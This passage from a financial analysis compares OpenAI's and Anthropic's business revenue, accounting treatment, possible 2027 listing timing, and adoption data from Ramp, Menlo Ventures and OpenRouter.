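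Shares in the companies that would receive these payments fell after the *Journal*'s report. On 4 December CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, fell 12 per cent and Nvidia fell 8 per cent. Nvidia's chief executive had also appeared before a Senate committee the day before, so OpenAI's sales can't account for all of Nvidia's fall.

### A listing in 2027

OpenAI has enough cash to choose when in 2027 to go public, but less freedom to delay until 2028. US accounting rules require managers to assess whether a company can pay its bills for a year after it issues its accounts. If OpenAI issued its 2026 accounts in March 2027 and expected to run out of cash in November 2027, it would have to explain how it planned to raise more, and possibly warn investors of substantial doubt about its survival. Under the middle forecast, it would not face this problem until 2028.

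A listing in spring 2027 would bring in money soonest. Publishing the S-1 would also start the countdown to Amazon's $35 billion, which is more than the entire private round OpenAI was struggling to complete. The prospectus would lead with the 2026 accounts. If fourth-quarter revenue is $12.5 billion and the operating loss matches the third quarter's, they will show revenue of about $35 billion, 2.7 times the 2025 figure, and an operating loss of nearly $49 billion, more than twice the 2025 loss.

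OpenAI would also have to explain the plateau, because a prospectus must describe known trends that are likely to affect future sales. Fund managers would have to judge in April or May whether growth had resumed, using at most one quarter's results. Rolfes thought investors would want "several more quarters of clean execution." The third quarter was a good start, but OpenAI has already missed a target early in the fourth.

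An autumn listing therefore looks more likely. By September 2027 OpenAI could report first-half results, which would show two quarters of renewed growth if its next models sell well. Waiting from spring to autumn would cost it another $25 billion to $45 billion in cash. It would also expose OpenAI to a fall in Anthropic's shares. In early December those shares traded at about 27 times run-rate revenue, a multiple that would value OpenAI at $1.35 trillion.

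## Which company leads among businesses: revenue, surveys and usage compared

According to the companies' own figures, businesses paid Anthropic about two and a half times as much as they paid OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. Adjusting for accounting differences narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Similar numbers of companies pay each, at least among the American firms for which the data is best, and most of Anthropic's customers also pay OpenAI.

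### Quarterly revenue and run rates

Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion in its amended prospectus, according to Rijo. The figure is unaudited, but Anthropic is legally liable for it. OpenAI's figure of $10 billion is less certain. *The Straits Times* attributed it to one anonymous person familiar with a call for investors, and OpenAI declined to comment. Still, the *Journal* saw documents on the results, and the figure fits OpenAI's run rates over the summer, so it is probably close.

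| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's figure divided by OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 1.7 |
| Third-quarter revenue times four | $67.8 billion | $40 billion | 1.7 |
| Run rate reported in the summer | $65 billion | $40 billion | 1.6 |
| Latest run rate | $80 billion (end of October) | $50 billion (end of November) | 1.6 |

OpenAI's latest run rate is 25 per cent higher than four times its third-quarter revenue, and Anthropic's is 18 per cent higher. Most of the difference arises because the run rates are more recent. If a company grows steadily through a quarter, its revenue for the quarter reflects its sales rate at the midpoint, in this case mid-August. Four times third-quarter revenue roughly matches the run rates both companies gave in the summer, and the later run rates include growth since then. The $80 billion run rate for Anthropic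 is Sacra's estimate, because Anthropic left its October figure blank in the amendment of 2 November.

Rolfes said of the two companies in Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* that "neither is reporting on a basis that would survive a Big Four audit". The criticism was fair, but Anthropic's recognised revenue has since turned out to be close to what its run rates implied.

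OpenAI's run rate is more doubtful. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reported that the $50 billion run rate OpenAI gave in October was $20 billion less than the figure it had given investors a month earlier. Blake describes the same drop, so it is less likely that one journalist confused the run rate with OpenAI's year-end forecast. Quarterly revenue is a safer basis for comparing the two companies.

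### How much of the lead is accounting?

Anthropic counts the full value of its cloud sales as revenue because it considers itself the principal in those sales. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

In her April memo, Dresser took $8 billion off Anthropic's $30 billion run rate. Gizmodo noted that this was enough to put Anthropic just behind OpenAI, which was at about $24 billion.

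In September a source familiar with Anthropic's finances gave Axios a much lower estimate. If Anthropic reported net, the source said, its revenue would fall by only 6 to 10 per cent, against the 27 per cent that Dresser's figures imply. Both estimates come from people who may have an interest in the answer, so it is worth checking what each requires. The reduction depends on how much of Anthropic's revenue comes through the clouds and how much of each sale they keep. If Amazon and Google account for 30 per cent of revenue, the top of Rolfes's range:

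- on the Axios source's estimate, the clouds keep 20 to 33 cents of each dollar (6 to 10 per cent ÷ 30 per cent)
- on Dresser's estimate, they keep 89 cents (27 per cent ÷ 30 per cent)

Anthropic would be very unlikely to sell through partners that kept 89 cents of every dollar. If cloud providers kept a third, about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue would have had to come through them for Dresser to be right, far more than Rolfes thought. The lower estimate is therefore more plausible.

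Dresser's deduction would no longer put OpenAI ahead. It would reduce Anthropic's third-quarter revenue to $12.4 billion, still 24 per cent more than OpenAI's. OpenAI would lead only if the deduction exceeded 41 per cent.

The comparison also leaves out some use of OpenAI's models. Since April, Microsoft has paid OpenAI no share of its revenue from reselling them. A bank that buys GPT models from Microsoft therefore adds nothing to OpenAI's revenue, while one that buys Claude from Amazon adds the full price to Anthropic's. For OpenAI to match Anthropic on a gross basis, its partners would have had to keep $7 billion from sales of its models in the third quarter. That would be a very large amount, but part of Anthropic's lead does come from businesses that pay someone else for OpenAI's technology.

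Outsiders may soon learn more about Anthropic's reasoning. As Axios noted, the SEC will release its correspondence with the company. It normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which means mid-December at the earliest.

### Three meanings of "enterprise"

Anthropic's prospectus splits revenue by how customers pay. In the first nine months of 2026, consumption-based revenue was $26.3 billion, or 79 per cent of the total, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion, according to Sacra. The 79 per cent is not the share that comes from businesses, because both categories include businesses and individuals. For example, a student who spends $30 on the API counts towards consumption, while a law firm with 50 Team seats counts towards subscriptions.

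Another possible measure is the 74 per cent of revenue that came from customers spending at least $100,000 a year, but this leaves out every small company. PitchBook's 80 per cent estimate dates from June, before Anthropic published its accounts.

Businesses and consumers each supplied about half of OpenAI's revenue at the end of September, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026), so businesses paid OpenAI roughly $5 billion in the third quarter. The table compares that with a range for Anthropic's business revenue, from 74 to 80 per cent of its total. It takes the whole cloud deduction from Anthropic's business revenue, because few consumers buy Claude through Amazon or Google.

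| Deduction for the clouds' share | Anthropic's total revenue | Anthropic's business revenue | Business revenue divided by OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $17.0 billion | $12.5–13.6 billion | 2.5–2.7 |
| 6% (Axios' source, low) | $15.9 billion | $11.5–12.5 billion | 2.3–2.5 |
| 10% (Axios' source, high) | $15.3 billion | $10.9–11.9 billion | 2.2–2.4 |
| 27% (Dresser) | $12.4 billion | $8.0–9.0 billion | 1.6–1.8 |

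Anthropic leads in every row. Its lead is bigger in business revenue than in total revenue because about half of OpenAI's sales still come from consumers.

Anthropic's lead shrank in relative terms over the summer, though. If businesses supplied 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue throughout the year and about 43 per cent of OpenAI's in the second quarter, they paid Anthropic $9.2 billion that quarter, 3.2 times the $2.9 billion they paid OpenAI. The ratio fell to 2.7 in the third quarter, as OpenAI's business revenue grew by about 70 per cent and Anthropic's by 47 per cent. Anthropic still added more than twice as much business revenue in dollars.

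### The Menlo Ventures survey

Menlo Ventures, which surveyed about 500 American decision-makers in November 2025, estimated that Anthropic had 40 per cent of companies' spending on language models and 54 per cent of the coding market. It put OpenAI at 27 per cent of spending and Google at 21 per cent.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it gains if buyers and other investors think Claude is winning. The revenue figures for 2025 also give some reason for caution about its survey. If businesses supplied only a third of OpenAI's $13.1 billion revenue that year, they paid it about $4.4 billion. They paid Anthropic about $3.7 billion, or 80 per cent of its revenue. Menlo may well have been right about models sold through an API, where Anthropic was strongest, but its 40 per cent figure is a poor guide to companies' total spending on the two suppliers.

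The survey is also more than a year old. It predates Cowork, GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's decision to concentrate on businesses, so it can't show who leads now.

### What Ramp's card data show

Ramp issues corporate cards and sells software for paying bills, so it can see which AI companies its customers pay. Each month it publishes an index showing the percentage of customers that paid each one for subscriptions or tokens. Ramp gains publicity from the index but doesn't compete with OpenAI or Anthropic.

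| 2026 | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI | Paid for any AI | Paid both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% | 46.8% | 8.6% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | 50.6% | 16.1% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 56.8% | 28.6% |

The January figures come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), the April figures from Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, and the October figures from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) by Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist. The last column is the smallest possible share of companies that paid both suppliers, calculated from the other three columns. In October, for example, the two suppliers' shares, 44.8 and 40.6 per cent, add up to 85.4 per cent, but 56.8 per cent of companies paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 per cent must have paid both.

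Anthropic passed OpenAI in April and was 2.9 percentage points ahead by early summer, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. The lead was 4.0 points in August. It shrank to about 3 points in September, because OpenAI gained 0.8 points while Anthropic slipped slightly, then grew to 4.2 points in October.

Some of the rise since April may not be real growth. Between April and May each company's percentage jumped by almost seven points, more than the share of companies paying for any AI rose in the six months to October. A change in Ramp's sample or method seems a more likely cause than thousands of companies adding a second supplier in the same month. VentureBeat (2026) put the sample at more than 50,000 American companies in May, and Sizov (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, put it at more than 70,000 by August. The gap between Anthropic and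 OpenAI in any one month is more reliable than either company's growth over a period that includes that jump.

Ramp's customers are not typical, either. Ramp is popular in Silicon Valley, so technology companies are over-represented, and many large enterprises use other providers such as American Express. More than half of Ramp's customers paid for AI in September, but the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presented the series as evidence that more than half of "all businesses" did.

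The enterprises missing from Ramp's data include many of the companies that can spend tens of millions of dollars a year. When a company buys models through a cloud provider, its card or bill records may also show only a payment to that provider. Ramp's data is therefore good evidence about small and medium-sized American companies, especially in technology, but much weaker evidence about banks, insurers or companies abroad.

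### Counting customers hides who pays the most

Ramp counts a company that pays $20 a month the same as one that pays $1 million. In October the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, firms in the top tenth spent $801, and those in the top 1 per cent spent $10,200. If each had 100 employees, the median firm would pay $1,632 a month and a firm in the top 1 per cent would pay about $1 million, as much as 625 median firms.

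Kharazian wrote that 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of the revenue Ramp sees going to OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. This helps explain how Anthropic can have more than twice OpenAI's business revenue with only a tenth more customers in Ramp's data. Anthropic probably has more of the heaviest spenders as customers, or gets a larger share of their budgets. Ramp's published data don't show which, because they don't include the amounts each supplier receives.

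Ramp publishes some growth rates, and those have favoured OpenAI. In August, Kharazian said that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's customers in the third quarter. He said that developers were increasingly choosing GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Fable 5 had disappointed because of its price and the requirement that Anthropic keep users' data for 30 days. Anthropic still had more paying customers throughout, but headlines that month went further than the data. Sizov announced in a headline that OpenAI was overtaking Anthropic among business users, and Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, described a shift in the competition.

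In October, spending on tokens rose by 2.1 per cent at OpenAI and 0.5 per cent at Anthropic. The small rise at OpenAI fits its flat run rate that autumn. Anthropic's is harder to square with Sacra's estimate that its run rate grew by an average of about 7 per cent a month from July to October. Anthropic may have grown mainly in August and September, or among large and foreign companies that Ramp doesn't cover. Or the $80 billion estimate may be too high. Anthropic's fourth-quarter accounts will be the first good test.

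### Companies that pay both

At least 64 per cent of Anthropic's customers in Ramp's October data also paid OpenAI, and at least 70 per cent of OpenAI's customers also paid Anthropic. The true percentages are higher, because the calculation assumes that every company paying for AI paid one of the two, whereas some paid only Google or another supplier.

Anthropic's gains mostly did not come at OpenAI's expense, a possibility Ramp had raised in February. Between January and April, before the apparent break in the series, Anthropic gained 14.9 points and OpenAI lost 3.6. Most of the companies that started paying Anthropic had either kept OpenAI or never used it.

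A company that pays both OpenAI and Anthropic can shift its spending between them without closing either account. Suppose a software firm spends $100,000 a month, $80,000 of it on Claude and $20,000 on GPT models. If its engineers prefer a new version of Codex, the two amounts can swap within weeks. Anthropic's revenue from the firm falls by three quarters, but Ramp still counts the firm as a customer of both. Sacra reported that companies move work back and forth as new models come out, so small monthly changes in Ramp's index could hide large shifts in spending.

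Managers can also change how much their company spends without changing supplier. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) described businesses that had set cheaper models as the default for all staff. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell by 41 per cent, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September.

Kharazian was doubtful about Anthropic's lead from the start. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) noted that when Ramp first reported the lead in May, he also published a list of reasons to be pessimistic about the company. In the seven months since, Anthropic has kept its lead in customers, and its net revenue retention was still about 900 per cent in September, even though some customers had moved business elsewhere. That revenue is less secure in future because customers can switch easily. So far, Anthropic has lost some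 well-known accounts to switching, such as Spellbook and Rippling, but has kept its overall lead.

### OpenRouter, Google and a third competitor

OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one API and publishes how many tokens each model processes. In the week ending 18 August, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third and Claude Opus 5 ninth, according to Sacra. OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80 per cent less than three weeks earlier.

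Token counts are weak evidence about revenue, and OpenRouter warns that they don't translate directly into requests, users or spending. A million input tokens cost $4 on Opus 5.5 and $0.20 on Luna, so OpenAI has to process 20 million on Luna to earn what Anthropic earns from one million on Opus. In Ramp's data, the most advanced models, such as Opus, Fable and Sol, processed 45 per cent of tokens in late summer, but such models accounted for 69.5 per cent of spending in October.

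OpenRouter's users are also atypical, since they chose a service designed for switching models easily. Ramp found that only 3.6 per cent of businesses used such routing platforms. The rankings are most useful as an early sign of which models developers are trying.

By that measure Google is gaining. Forlini, citing OpenRouter, wrote that Google's Neon model, released in late November, was already "quietly taking marketshare". The other evidence on Google is inconsistent. In Menlo's surveys, its share of companies' spending rose from 7 per cent in 2023 to 21 per cent in 2025. But only 4.5 per cent of Ramp's customers paid Google for AI in January 2026. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) had reported a gain of 0.7 points for Google in November.

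Ramp probably undercounts Google. A company that gets the Gemini model as part of its Google Workspace subscription, or uses it through Google's cloud, may have no separate AI bill for Ramp to find. Menlo asked people what they used, so its survey could count these companies. Google's true share among businesses is probably well above 4.5 per cent, but neither source shows how much that share has grown since the start of 2026. Google also benefits when businesses choose Claude, because it owns part of Anthropic and sells Claude on its cloud.

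SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, is growing faster in Ramp's data. In October, 6.3 per cent of companies were its customers, up 2.2 points in a month. Kharazian expects a three-way race, and compared SpaceXAI with Anthropic at an earlier stage because both started with a strong coding product. One month's growth is weak evidence for a forecast, but Anthropic's share of Ramp's customers rose from about 4 per cent to 19.5 per cent in the year to January 2026.

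New kinds of work could also change the ranking. Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, which favours Anthropic as long as developers prefer Claude. The share from customer service and support rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October. Kharazian thinks this work suits fast, cheap models. OpenAI has a clear price advantage there, because its Luna model costs a tenth as much per input token as Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's model for faster, lower-cost tasks.
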